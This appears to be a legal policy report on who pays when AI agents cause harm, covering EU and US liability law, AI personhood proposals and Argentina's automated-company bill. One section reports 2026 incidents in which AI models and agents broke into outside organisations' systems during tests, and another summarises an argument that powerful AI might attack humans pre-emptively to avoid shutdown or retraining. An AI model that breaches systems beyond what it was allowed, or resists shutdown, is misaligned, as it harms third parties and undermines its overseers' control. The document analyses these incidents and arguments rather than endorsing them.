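According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although an update that substantially changes one can make it a new product. Each member state must also transpose the directive into national law, and at least one is late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. Consumers generally can't enforce a directive against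 a private company until their state has transposed it, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. The Commission has until December 2030 to evaluate the directive's costs and benefits.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive as a companion law for claims that the product rules leave out. It would still have required fault but made it easier to connect that fault to the harm. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. Both businesses and consumers could have relied on the directive in claims against developers and deployers.

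The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules and help European businesses compete, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its work programme for that year, the Commission also gave a more practical reason, that it foresaw no agreement on the text. Neither reason amounts to a finding that victims could manage without the new rules.

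In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act is a regulatory law that authorities enforce with fines, and it gives an injured person no right to compensation. Supporters of new rules also point to harm done before a model's release, which Jahangir (2026) raises with the member of parliament Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

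### American courts and bills

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts are still deciding whether AI systems are products. The best-known decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her son Sewell Setzer, who had begun using the Character.AI chatbot app shortly after turning 14. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

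This distinction should help people harmed by AI agents, because deleting a file expresses no idea. But the ruling only allowed the case to proceed, assuming Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope.

Other courts seem to be moving in the same direction. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes *Garcia* as extending to AI an approach that courts had developed for social media, based on how software is designed and what it does. Plaintiffs are still hedging, though, and the complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's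 allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports a suit over business losses, in which a California business owner alleges that inaccurate business and legal advice from ChatGPT led to flawed confidentiality agreements.

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, added by AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute foreseeability and causation or argue that another company was at fault. A victim who sues in negligence must still prove that the defendant was negligent.

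The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead shield developers from some claims if they published information about their models. Neither appears to have become law. The industry's position is also in dispute. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposed.

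The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published a model bill for state legislatures called *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The bill would classify the most powerful AI models as products under existing state law and treat the developer as the manufacturer, unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Courts could not treat a model as a legal person. The bill would also void contracts in which a developer passes its liability to other businesses, which directly addresses the bargaining problem that Interface describes.

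The bill covers only general-purpose models that were trained with 10²⁶ computing operations and could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled. It excludes smaller models, even though they can also delete files. Because the bill builds on existing product liability law, people who have lost only money would probably still face that law's usual limits.

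### Who pays for the deleted files?

Suppose consumers suffered $1 million of the $3 million loss in the purchasing-agent case and businesses suffered the other $2 million. Of the consumers' loss, $300,000 is the cost of recovering files and $700,000 is the value of irreplaceable photographs to their owners.

If the consumers live in an EU country that has transposed the directive, and the agent went on the market after 9 December 2026, they have a strong claim, because the public can expect a purchasing agent not to delete strangers' photographs. The consumers can sue whoever built the agent. They can also sue the developer of the underlying model if the model itself was defective, though the developer may reply that the problem lay in how others designed the agent around the model. The firm is a manufacturer only if it built the agent or put its own name on it. If it bought a finished agent,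 the consumers would have to prove that the firm was careless.

The consumers should recover the $300,000, unless the hosting service has a backup and can restore the files at no cost. Whether they recover the other $700,000 depends on whether national law compensates for sentimental value. American consumers are worse off, because they would have to persuade a court that the agent is a product and that losing files counts as damage to property, since strict liability there does not usually cover purely financial loss. Otherwise they would have to prove negligence.

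The businesses have no claim under the directive, because they are not natural persons and they used the data professionally. Even a sole trader would fail on the second point. Their contract with the hosting service may entitle them to some compensation, but such contracts often cap damages at a few months' fees. In their remaining option, a negligence claim, they have a good argument that a careful firm would not have let a purchasing agent delete files. But courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and courts disagree about whether records on someone else's server are property.

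If nobody was careless and national law doesn't compensate for sentimental value, no one has to pay for $2.7 million of the $3 million, except as the hosting contract provides. If the businesses win only against the firm, they would get roughly $417,000 of their $2 million, even if the developer paid the consumers and asked the firm for nothing. The firm has only $500,000 and also owes the seller $400,000, so it could pay about 21 cents on the dollar.

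### Was anyone hard to find after the 2026 test incidents?

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases, all in security tests built by the same outside partner. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

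The responsible companies were easy to identify in these cases because each developer came forward. In Anthropic's case, a court might have to divide the blame between the developer and its testing partner, as courts routinely do. Breach may not be hard to prove either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security".

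But these incidents are a biased sample, because any incident a developer discloses has a known source. The incidents were also hard to detect. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts and did not discover a fourth incident, from January, until August. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A victim who saw only an unknown intruder could not have run that search.

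Intent is also difficult to prove. American anti-hacking law mostly punishes people who act knowingly, and Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's apparent intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Negligence doesn't require intent, but the harm must have been foreseeable. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) describes the escape of OpenAI's models as a scenario the developers had not anticipated. After so many disclosures, the next developer will struggle to argue that it did not anticipate an escape.

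Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted companies held accountable but was not suing as of August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, 2026). In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, relying on section 1714.46 to stop the company from blaming its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). California brought its own case in November, and OpenAI complained that the state was singling it out (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). These cases may produce the first rulings on the section, but the nonprofit's could fail solely because it was not the victim of the attack.

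### Which gaps are real?

An agent's unpredictability doesn't necessarily prevent liability. Manufacturers in the EU can be liable for unexpected behaviour, and defendants in California can't blame the AI as a defence. Legislatures could close or narrow most of the remaining gaps in liability by amending existing law.

| Gap | Possible amendment |
|---|---|
| Businesses can't use the EU's strict liability rules for lost records | Cover professional data, perhaps only for small businesses |
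| Nobody is liable if the agent was not defective and nobody was careless | Make deployers or developers strictly liable for certain harms |
| A developer may escape product liability for harm done in tests | Treat tests that reach outside systems as putting a product into service |
| Victims suing in negligence lack evidence | Extend the EU's disclosure rules and presumptions to these claims |
| American courts may not treat an AI agent as a product | Define it as one by statute |
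| Victims may not know that an agent harmed them, or whose it was | Require logs and prompt notice to anyone affected |
| The liable company can't pay | Require insurance or a deposit |

The European Parliament and Council deliberately excluded businesses because they wanted to protect natural persons. They left out professional data to avoid too many lawsuits. Large companies can keep backups, buy insurance and negotiate contracts. But a corner shop is in much the same position as a family, so a limited extension of this protection to small businesses would be reasonable.

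An AI agent's autonomy matters most when the harm involves neither a defect nor carelessness, because victims can't sue the agent as they could sue a human employee. Strict liability for deployers would fill that gap, but it would also make careful firms pay for accidents they could not have prevented. Some would then stop using agents for work where the benefits outweigh the harm.

Changing who is liable doesn't help victims if the liable company has no money. The directive permits but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without public funds.

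## Which special legal categories for AI agents have been proposed?

Most proposals for a special legal category are meant for cases where nobody is liable for the harm an AI agent causes or the liable company can't pay. A few have other aims, such as explaining how software can make contracts or giving very capable AI systems a reason not to fight humans. The proposals differ most in where the agent's money would come from and which people would still be responsible for the agent.

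### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study several ways of dealing with damage by robots. The last option was to create a legal status "in the long run" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, making them "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution had no legal force, and Parliament added that for the present a human must be responsible.

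Members thought existing rules worked when a victim could trace the harm to a maker, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. They feared that victims of a robot that learned from its own experience might have no such person to sue. The revised Product Liability Directive has since narrowed that gap by allowing manufacturers to be held liable for behaviour they did not expect.

The resolution has no rule for funding electronic persons, but other options on its list could have provided one. Producers or owners would buy compulsory insurance, as car owners do, and a fund would pay where no insurance existed. Those who paid into the fund might get limited liability in return. A public register would link each robot to its fund by a number, so anyone dealing with the robot could look up how much the fund would pay for damage to property. These measures would work equally well if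 the robot remained ordinary property.

The purchasing agent would not have qualified anyway, because it is only software and Parliament's definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support".

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against the idea, which they called "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (quoted in Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). By June the letter had 257 signatories, according to Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog (2018). They argued that none of the available legal models fits a robot. A status based on that of human beings would give the robot human rights, with dignity, pay and citizenship among their examples (quoted in Gizmodo). A status based on that of companies would require humans to direct the entity, and a trust would require a human trustee.

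The human rights argument mostly fails, since Parliament had proposed a duty to pay damages, not human rights. The argument about companies is stronger. Alexander and colleagues explain that when a river becomes a legal person, the person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. An electronic person would either need people like these to manage its money and answer claims, or have to do both itself, and Parliament had not chosen between the two.

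### Why the Commission's experts rejected the idea

The Commission had also set up a group of independent legal experts, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the group concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. They reasoned that harm from even fully autonomous technology generally comes from risks that the law can attribute to existing people or companies. Where it can't, they preferred to place new duties on those people or companies rather than create a new kind of legal person.

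The experts' best argument is that even a robot with duties and no rights would need somebody to fund it. They imagined a driverless car liable for its own accidents. If the car had too little money, victims would pursue whoever benefited from the car, and courts would have to decide when to pierce the "electronic veil". If it had enough to pay what existing insurance pays, its personality would be "a mere formality".

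However, a separate pool of money can be useful even if it is no larger. In the purchasing-agent case, the seller competes with the owners of the deleted files for the firm's $500,000, but the seller could not claim from a pool reserved for the owners. An insurance policy or a trust could protect the money in the same way without making the agent a legal person.

The experts wanted strict liability for operators of technology that typically causes significant harm in public places, such as delivery robots. The operator would be whoever controls the risk and also benefits from the technology. That could be the deployer or a developer that keeps updating the system, and whichever had more control would be liable.

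Strict liability of this kind would not normally cover the purchasing agent, which moves nothing around in public. For software that does a human assistant's job, the experts suggested making operators liable as they would be for a human assistant. This would nearly fill the gap where nobody was careless and no product was defective. It still requires a standard for judging the software's mistakes. The experts would use the human standard until the software outperforms people, then compare it with similar technology. The result would also vary by country. A German employer, for example, can often escape liability in tort by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully.

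The European Parliament soon gave up on electronic persons. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, it called legal personality for AI unnecessary and asked for the main alternative, strict liability for operators of high-risk systems. The Commission never proposed strict liability for operators. It proposed the milder AI Liability Directive instead and later withdrew it.

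### Limited powers for commercial agents

The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner proposed a more modest status in 2018. Under German law, a contract requires each side to declare its intention to be bound. Teubner considers it a fiction to treat terms that software chose as the declaration of a person who never saw them. He would give software "partial legal capacity", which would let it make contracts on someone else's behalf but not own anything. The user would be a party to the contract and would be liable for the software's wrongful decisions, much as an employer is for an employee's.

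Teubner's rule would let victims recover damages even if no human had been careless, as long as the software's own decision fell below the required standard. It would be less helpful to a seller who took an order from the purchasing agent. A firm is ordinarily bound by orders it places through a tool, but if the agent is a representative, the firm could argue that a $400,000 order exceeded the agent's authority. The seller would then have to prove apparent authority, and could not recover from the agent instead, because it owns nothing. A statute based on Teubner's idea would need to make the user responsible for such orders.

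Representation also doesn't help when the harm comes from many systems interacting and nobody can tell which one went wrong. In 2021, Teubner and Anna Beckers proposed a collective fund for these cases, with contributions from the industry concerned.

Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor would allow some agents to acquire money of their own, but only gradually. They distinguish legal subjectivity, the abstract possibility of having rights and duties, from full legal personality. An AI system might be a candidate for personality but not need it if other rules already provide the same protection. They also think legislators should decide whether to grant personality, because AI differs too much from existing legal persons for judges to extend the category by analogy.

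A legislature could begin by setting technical standards for certain systems and recognising the contracts they make, while the rights and debts still belonged to the users or owners. It could then limit the users' or owners' liability to the money they had committed to the system, provided they kept to the contract terms and did not act fraudulently. By then the system would look much like a small company, and the law could recognise it as a person. This would mainly help deployers, since a firm could try an unpredictable agent without risking everything it owns.

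In a detailed proposal, Diana Mocanu of the University of Helsinki compares the AI agent to a Roman slave who traded with a fund provided by the master. The agent could enter into transactions that bind the assets assigned to it, and people harmed by the agent could claim against the same assets. The standard of care expected of the agent would depend on its technical certification, recorded on a distributed ledger (a shared database that no single party controls). The agent would pay tax on its income, and Mocanu suggests that the law may also have to require insurance.

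The insurance would matter more to victims than the legal status. Suppose the firm assigns $100,000 to its purchasing agent and the law limits its liability to that sum. The seller and the owners of the files have claims of $3.4 million, so they would recover about 3 cents on the dollar while the firm kept its other $400,000. Without the limit, they would recover about 15 cents. If the law kept the limit but also required $3 million of insurance for harm to outsiders, the owners of the files would recover their whole loss and the seller would get a quarter of its bill.

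Leibo and colleagues propose a more general version of this approach. They expect a "Cambrian explosion" of new kinds of personhood, and would let societies split up the usual bundle of rights and responsibilities to choose a different set for each problem. A trading agent might need a registered identity and something to lose if it breaks a contract, while a companion chatbot might need neither. They also warn that making software seem like a person can exploit people's social instincts. They offer a method for designing legal categories, so the source of the money and the liability of the people behind the agent would vary by case.

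### Should more autonomy bring fewer rights?

The law professor Nadia Banteka argues that the law should narrow an AI system's rights and duties as the system becomes more autonomous, aware or intentional. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a forum post whose title misspells her name, explains her reasoning. If more autonomous systems had greater legal personhood, developers would be best shielded from liability for the systems they can control least.

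The post illustrates this by comparing a chatbot that tells a user how to attack an electricity grid and cause a blackout with an autonomous agent that carries out such an attack itself. On an ordinary sliding scale, the developer might be liable for the chatbot's advice but not for the agent's attack. Banteka's inverted scale would reverse this, giving developers good reason to test their most autonomous systems before release.

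Her argument about incentives is persuasive for highly autonomous systems, but it gives little reason to let simpler software protect its developer. Waiting for instructions doesn't make a defective chatbot less dangerous, and product liability law may already make the developer pay. A legislature that wanted only the stricter half of the scale could refuse to make any AI system a legal person. If it adopted the whole scale, developers would have an incentive to make their products seem less autonomous, perhaps by adding token approval steps.

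The post also identifies cases that the inverted scale doesn't solve, such as when the developer is bankrupt or unknown, or when another AI system built the agent. Keeping the developer liable achieves nothing in these cases, which are also among the hardest under existing law.

### Property and contracts as a safety measure

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, are more concerned with preventing conflict than with compensation. In a 2024 article, they consider future AI systems whose goals differ from those of humans. Under current law, people can switch off such a system, retrain it or take whatever it has earned. A sufficiently powerful system might therefore do better by attacking first, and humans who expected this would have the same reason to attack.

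Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking although both would prefer peace. Suppose each side gets 3 points if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 point each instead of 3.

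Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by allowing AI systems to own property, make contracts and sue for certain wrongs. A system that could sell its work and keep the proceeds would have something to lose in a war, and so would its human customers. If trade added 2 points for each side, peace would be worth 5 and neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. They expect less from a bare right not to be switched off, because humans would gain nothing by respecting it.

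In this example, however, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Trade makes peace stable once both sides trust each other, but it doesn't create that trust. The gains from trade may also shrink if AI systems can eventually do nearly everything better and more cheaply than humans, while the gains from a successful attack grow. And a hostile system could use its money to buy computing power or pay people to help it. Salib and Goldstein's case for rights is therefore strongest while AI systems are capable enough to threaten humans but still have a lot to gain from dealing with them.

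Little of this applies to the purchasing agent, because the firm wants it to spend the firm's money as instructed, not to keep earnings of its own. If an AI system worked for itself, its earnings could pay damages, but there might be no deployer to cover a shortfall. The proposal leaves open how far the developer would remain liable.

### The case against new legal persons

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published the best-known academic case against electronic persons in 2017. They accept that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person, but they care whether doing so benefits those whom the law already protects. They see no moral duty to create electronic persons, partly because engineers can choose not to build machines that have moral claims. The decision then depends on the benefits and drawbacks, and they think the drawbacks are too great.

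They mainly worry that people would use robots to shield themselves from liability. An owner could give the riskiest work to a robot with few assets, collect the profits and leave victims to sue the robot. Courts sometimes hold owners liable for a company's debts, but rarely, and they may have no rule that lets them do so for a new kind of entity.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant give the example of the International Tin Council, which a group of states used to influence the price of tin. When the price collapsed in 1985, the Council could not pay its debts. The creditors sued the member states, but the English courts held that the debts belonged to the Council alone. The judges had no precedent or clear principle of international law that would have let them hold the states liable.

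A robot that nobody answers for, like Bayern's ownerless company, would be worse still. The law could require its creator to deposit money at the start, but the robot might spend it. Bryson and her co-authors point out that a human who can't pay may still have to apologise or go to prison, and they doubt that either sanction would work on a robot. Somebody would also have to represent the robot in court. And money alone is not enough without a way to sue. The United Nations, for example, has funds, but there is no reliable procedure for suing it.

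This is a strong objection to any status that limits the owner's liability without requiring much money in return. It is weaker against Teubner's proposal, which leaves the user liable. The Tin Council's creditors lost partly because no rule made the member states pay, and a legislature could include such a rule when creating the new entity. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant concede that very careful planning might make robots accountable. But every rule that keeps owners liable removes some of the protection that makes the new status attractive to them.

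Baeyaert, a later critic, shares Seng and Tan's point that companies have people behind them, and adds that developers would have less reason to design and test an AI carefully if it were legally recognised and they could blame it. He finds that the EU, the United States and China all prefer to regulate the people and companies responsible for AI. He would still allow limited recognition in some contexts, with final liability on humans. That might help a victim establish which system acted, but it would not add anyone new who could pay.

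### What has the Law Commission said?

The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper described legal personality for AI as a "perhaps, radical" option. It might fill gaps in liability and encourage innovation by separating developers from the liabilities of their systems. It might also encourage AI systems to behave safely, if they could be liable and had an incentive to avoid liability. The Law Commission also warned that legal personality could create liability shields, and that letting AI systems hold money would be complex. The first risk is almost the same as the benefit to innovation, since separating developers from liability could also prevent victims from recovering damages from them.

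It also asked which systems would qualify, and noted that scholars have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as tests. Awareness seems out of place in a test for a commercial status. Parliament or the courts would also need to set a standard of care. The usual comparison with a reasonable professional fits badly if a system is better than humans at some parts of a job and worse at others. In July 2025, the Law Commission doubted that any AI system was yet advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but expected the option to attract more attention as the technology improved.

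The Law Commission has since taken a different approach in its consultation *Product liability*, which opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027. It provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, however they are supplied, and to let people claim compensation for destroyed or corrupted data. If a claimant faced exceptional difficulty in proving a defect, a court could presume one unless the defendant showed otherwise. None of the main proposals would make an AI system a legal person. The Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027.

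According to *AI liability clarified?*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in its 2026 statement that English law can already resolve most disputes about AI liability without special legislation. But it also concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. If the purchasing agent's deletion of files was unforeseeable, its victims in England would have to seek compensation mainly from the firm, which can't afford to pay.

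### How the proposals compare

The table includes the Expert Group's approach for comparison, although it creates no new legal status.

| Proposal | What the agent could do in law | Source of assets | Remaining human liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2017 | Owe damages, and possibly deal with others independently | Not settled, but perhaps insurance or a fund | Possibly limited for those who pay into a fund or buy insurance |
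| Teubner | Represent its user in contracts | None of its own | User answers much as an employer would |
| Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor | Make contracts and, in time, hold assets | Money committed by users or owners | Limited to that money, under conditions |
| Mocanu | Make transactions and owe damages | Assigned assets, perhaps with compulsory insurance | Mostly limited to the assigned assets |
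| Leibo and colleagues | Varies with the problem | Varies | Varies |
| Banteka | Less as its autonomy increases | Not settled | Greatest for the most autonomous systems |
| Salib and Goldstein | Own property, make contracts and sue | Its own earnings | Not settled |
| Baeyaert | Limited capacities in some contexts | Not settled | Humans keep final liability |
| Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies | Nothing | Operators, producers and their insurers | Full, with strict liability for some operators |

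## What would Argentina's bill change, and what do the American bans forbid?

Academics wrote most of the proposals for giving AI agents a legal status, but governments have started to act too. In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a companies bill that it promotes as creating a "non-human corporation", while four American states have banned legal personhood for AI. The Argentine bill requires more humans than the slogan suggests, and the American laws forbid something that courts don't recognise anyway. Neither the bill nor the bans would stop an owner from putting a risky agent in a company with very little money.

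### One label and one new type of company

The bill entered Congress through the Senate and would repeal Law 19.550, Argentina's general companies law, as Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reported. Very little of it concerns AI. The published text, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is still headed "preliminary draft" and has more than 270 articles. One covers automated companies, and eight cover a new type of company called the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO).

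Article 14 defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. The term is a label that can apply to a company of any type. An automated company must declare in its articles of association that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any damage its algorithms or agents cause to others.

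The rule on damage doesn't mention fault, so a court could read it as imposing strict liability, which would help victims when an agent causes harm but nobody was careless. But it could also read the rule as merely confirming that victims should sue the company because they can't sue the software. Adding a few words to the article would settle the question.

A company could avoid being classed as automated by keeping one employee for daily operations. It would have little reason to do so, because Article 14 doesn't require automated companies to hold insurance or a deposit. The article also gives them no special privileges.

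A DAO makes some or all of its decisions through a software protocol, which need not involve AI. The protocol often runs on a blockchain, a type of distributed ledger. Under the bill, a company that uses such technology only to keep records doesn't count as a DAO. Members can hold their shares as digital tokens, and the protocol must ensure that only people or companies with a verified identity can acquire them.

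| | Automated company | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A label for a company of any type | A type of company |
| Owners | At least one person or company | Members with a verified identity |
| Required human | An administrator, or someone acting for a company that is the administrator | At least one registered legal representative |
| Founder's liability | No special rule in Article 14 | Unlimited for the costs of setting up, until registration |
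| Compliance officer | No special rule in Article 14 | A legal representative, if anti-money-laundering law requires registration |
| Liability for the software | The company's assets, for damage | The company's assets, for damage and other obligations |

The last row could matter to suppliers because the DAO rules expressly cover obligations that the protocol incurs automatically, while Article 14 mentions only damage. A supplier with an unpaid bill would have to rely on ordinary contract law to show that an AI agent's order bound an automated company.

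### How many humans does a "non-human corporation" need?

The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) says the proposal would make human shareholders optional and let AI agents own a company "with no shareholders at all". The first claim is right in a limited sense, because one company can own another. The second doesn't match the bill's text. Article 1 requires a company to have at least one person who commits to contribute something to it, and the bill allows only humans and legal persons as members, which excludes AI agents.

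This is close to current law. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, published before the bill, explained that Argentine law requires a company to have members, who may be humans or legal persons represented by humans. The bill would let single-member companies own other single-member companies, so the nearest human owner might be several companies away. It does not provide for a company without members, which Bayern's method would create.

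Article 88 also assigns management to one or more humans or legal persons. If the administrator is a legal person, it must appoint a human to do the job, and it is liable for what that human does. Delaware's draft would go further and let the AI agent itself be the manager.

Founders may be able to get around Article 88. Under the bill, most rules are defaults that founders can change, and courts must treat a rule as a default when in doubt. The bill also lets members of a simplified stock company design their own management structure. Founders could argue that these provisions allow them to hand management to software. A judge might well reply that Article 88 is mandatory, since otherwise nobody would owe the duties that the bill imposes on administrators.

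For DAOs, the bill explicitly requires at least one human to represent the organisation in any act that needs human involvement. The representative is liable only for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power, or a breach of the law, the articles or instructions. Someone who was merely careless could often escape liability, so The Next Web's claim that the bill needs "a human on the hook for its debts" is too strong.

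The founder's unlimited liability is narrower still, covering only the obligations incurred in forming and registering the DAO, and it ends when the registered DAO takes them over. If the DAO's software deleted a stranger's files a year later, the victim would have no claim against the founder under this rule. The founder might not be human, since the bill requires the representative to be human but the founder only to be a "person".

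The DAO needs a compliance officer only if it must register with the Financial Information Unit, Argentina's anti-money-laundering authority. One of its human representatives then takes the job. This gives the authority someone to contact, but it doesn't make that person liable to customers or accident victims.

The Next Web cites legal commentary that directors who configure or supervise the AI remain answerable for what it does. Article 14 doesn't mention them, so the argument has to rest on more general rules. Article 91 requires administrators to act loyally and with the diligence of a good businessperson, and they keep these duties even if they contract out the management of the business. It would be odd if they could escape these duties by using an AI agent instead of a management firm. However, a simplified stock company can limit or waive some of the duties that its administrators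 owe to it. An outside engineer who sets up the agent is not an administrator, so they don't owe these duties.

### Milei, Harari and Suleyman

*Empresas sin humanos* (Yeza, 2026) reports that President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, presented the plan in the *Financial Times* on 4 June 2026, and that the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied there four days later. According to The Next Web, Harari argued that company law exists partly to prevent gaps in liability, and that removing the clearly accountable human would create one. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region as a private empire.

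Milei answered on 18 June in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, it becomes more important to identify the assets that back them. He said someone cheated by an AI would be better off with "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than with no protection.

This is a good argument if the alternative is software that nobody is liable for. But a victim who could have sued the firm that deployed the agent may be worse off with a claim against a separate company. The bill doesn't ensure that the new company has enough net worth to make a claim worthwhile, because Article 30 lets members freely choose the amount of capital.

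Harari's objection is also only partly right about the bill's text. The bill keeps humans or legal persons in charge of a company and a human representative in every DAO. Under Articles 16 and 17, a company whose main and continuing business is criminal must be dissolved, and its members and administrators are liable for its debts, except for members who prove their good faith. A single serious accident would not meet that test, though, and in an ordinary case the humans could be easy to identify but owe the victims nothing.

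The two also disagree about punishment. In Milei's account, Harari says both that AI can't go to prison and that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, the equivalent of death. Milei thinks the second point undermines the first, and suggests that AI firms may be more cautious than human ones. But the bill doesn't give the agent ownership of anything. When an automated company fails, its members lose their investment, and the same model can keep working for another company. Whether the agent tries to avoid bankruptcy depends on its training and instructions.

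Milei's point about the Dutch East India Company is better supported. The company's power to govern territory, use military force and make treaties came from the state, and the rules on automated companies and DAOs grant no such powers.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, objected on different grounds. The Next Web reports that he thinks AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, and that developers should resist any illusion that agents are quasi-persons with rights. The bill largely avoids this objection because the legal person is the company, and the agent is something the company uses. Some people in the public debate have missed this distinction. The news agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), describes the bill as giving legal personality to AI itself.

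### The purchasing agent in an Argentine subsidiary

Suppose the firm in the purchasing-agent case puts its agent in an Argentine subsidiary with $50,000 and keeps its other $450,000. The subsidiary needs no staff for its ordinary operation, so it registers as an automated company.

The owners of the deleted files would have a clear defendant. If the court reads Article 14 as imposing strict liability, they would not have to prove that anyone was careless. But they and the seller would be claiming $3.4 million from a company that could pay about 1.5% of it.

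Article 18 limits members' liability to the contributions they have promised. By default, members pay in a quarter of their cash contributions at the start, and a liquidator can later demand the rest to pay the company's debts. If the firm had promised $200,000 and paid $50,000, the creditors could get another $150,000 from it. A well-advised firm would limit its liability to $50,000 by promising only that much.

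Article 3 gives the victims a better chance. It allows a court to disregard the company if its owners use it to break the law, act in bad faith or frustrate the rights of others. Claimants don't have to prove an intention to defraud, which makes the article more generous to them than the English rule on piercing the veil. The victims could argue that the firm frustrated their rights by giving a dangerous agent to a company that could never pay for an accident. The firm would answer that the bill lets members set the capital as they wish, and that courts must interpret the exception narrowly. It is hard to predict who would win.

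Under Article 3, owners who took part in the events also remain personally liable, according to their involvement and what they knew. If the firm's own staff gave the agent permission to delete files, this rule may be the victims' best way to get the $450,000. The firm's position would be even weaker if it had made itself the subsidiary's administrator, because it would then be jointly liable for the conduct of the human it appointed.

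The seller would get some warning from the word "Automatizada" in the subsidiary's name. It could also look up the articles of association, which show what the members promised to contribute. But the public file would contain no accounts, so the seller could not tell from it how much money the subsidiary had left.

### Where is the bill now?

Sturzenegger defended the bill before the Senate's General Legislation committee in June. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, reports that he said there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports that the bill raised doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Diario Judicial had already said the hardest legal problem was how to attribute intention and liability,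 and how to prove a case, when a business has no human operators.

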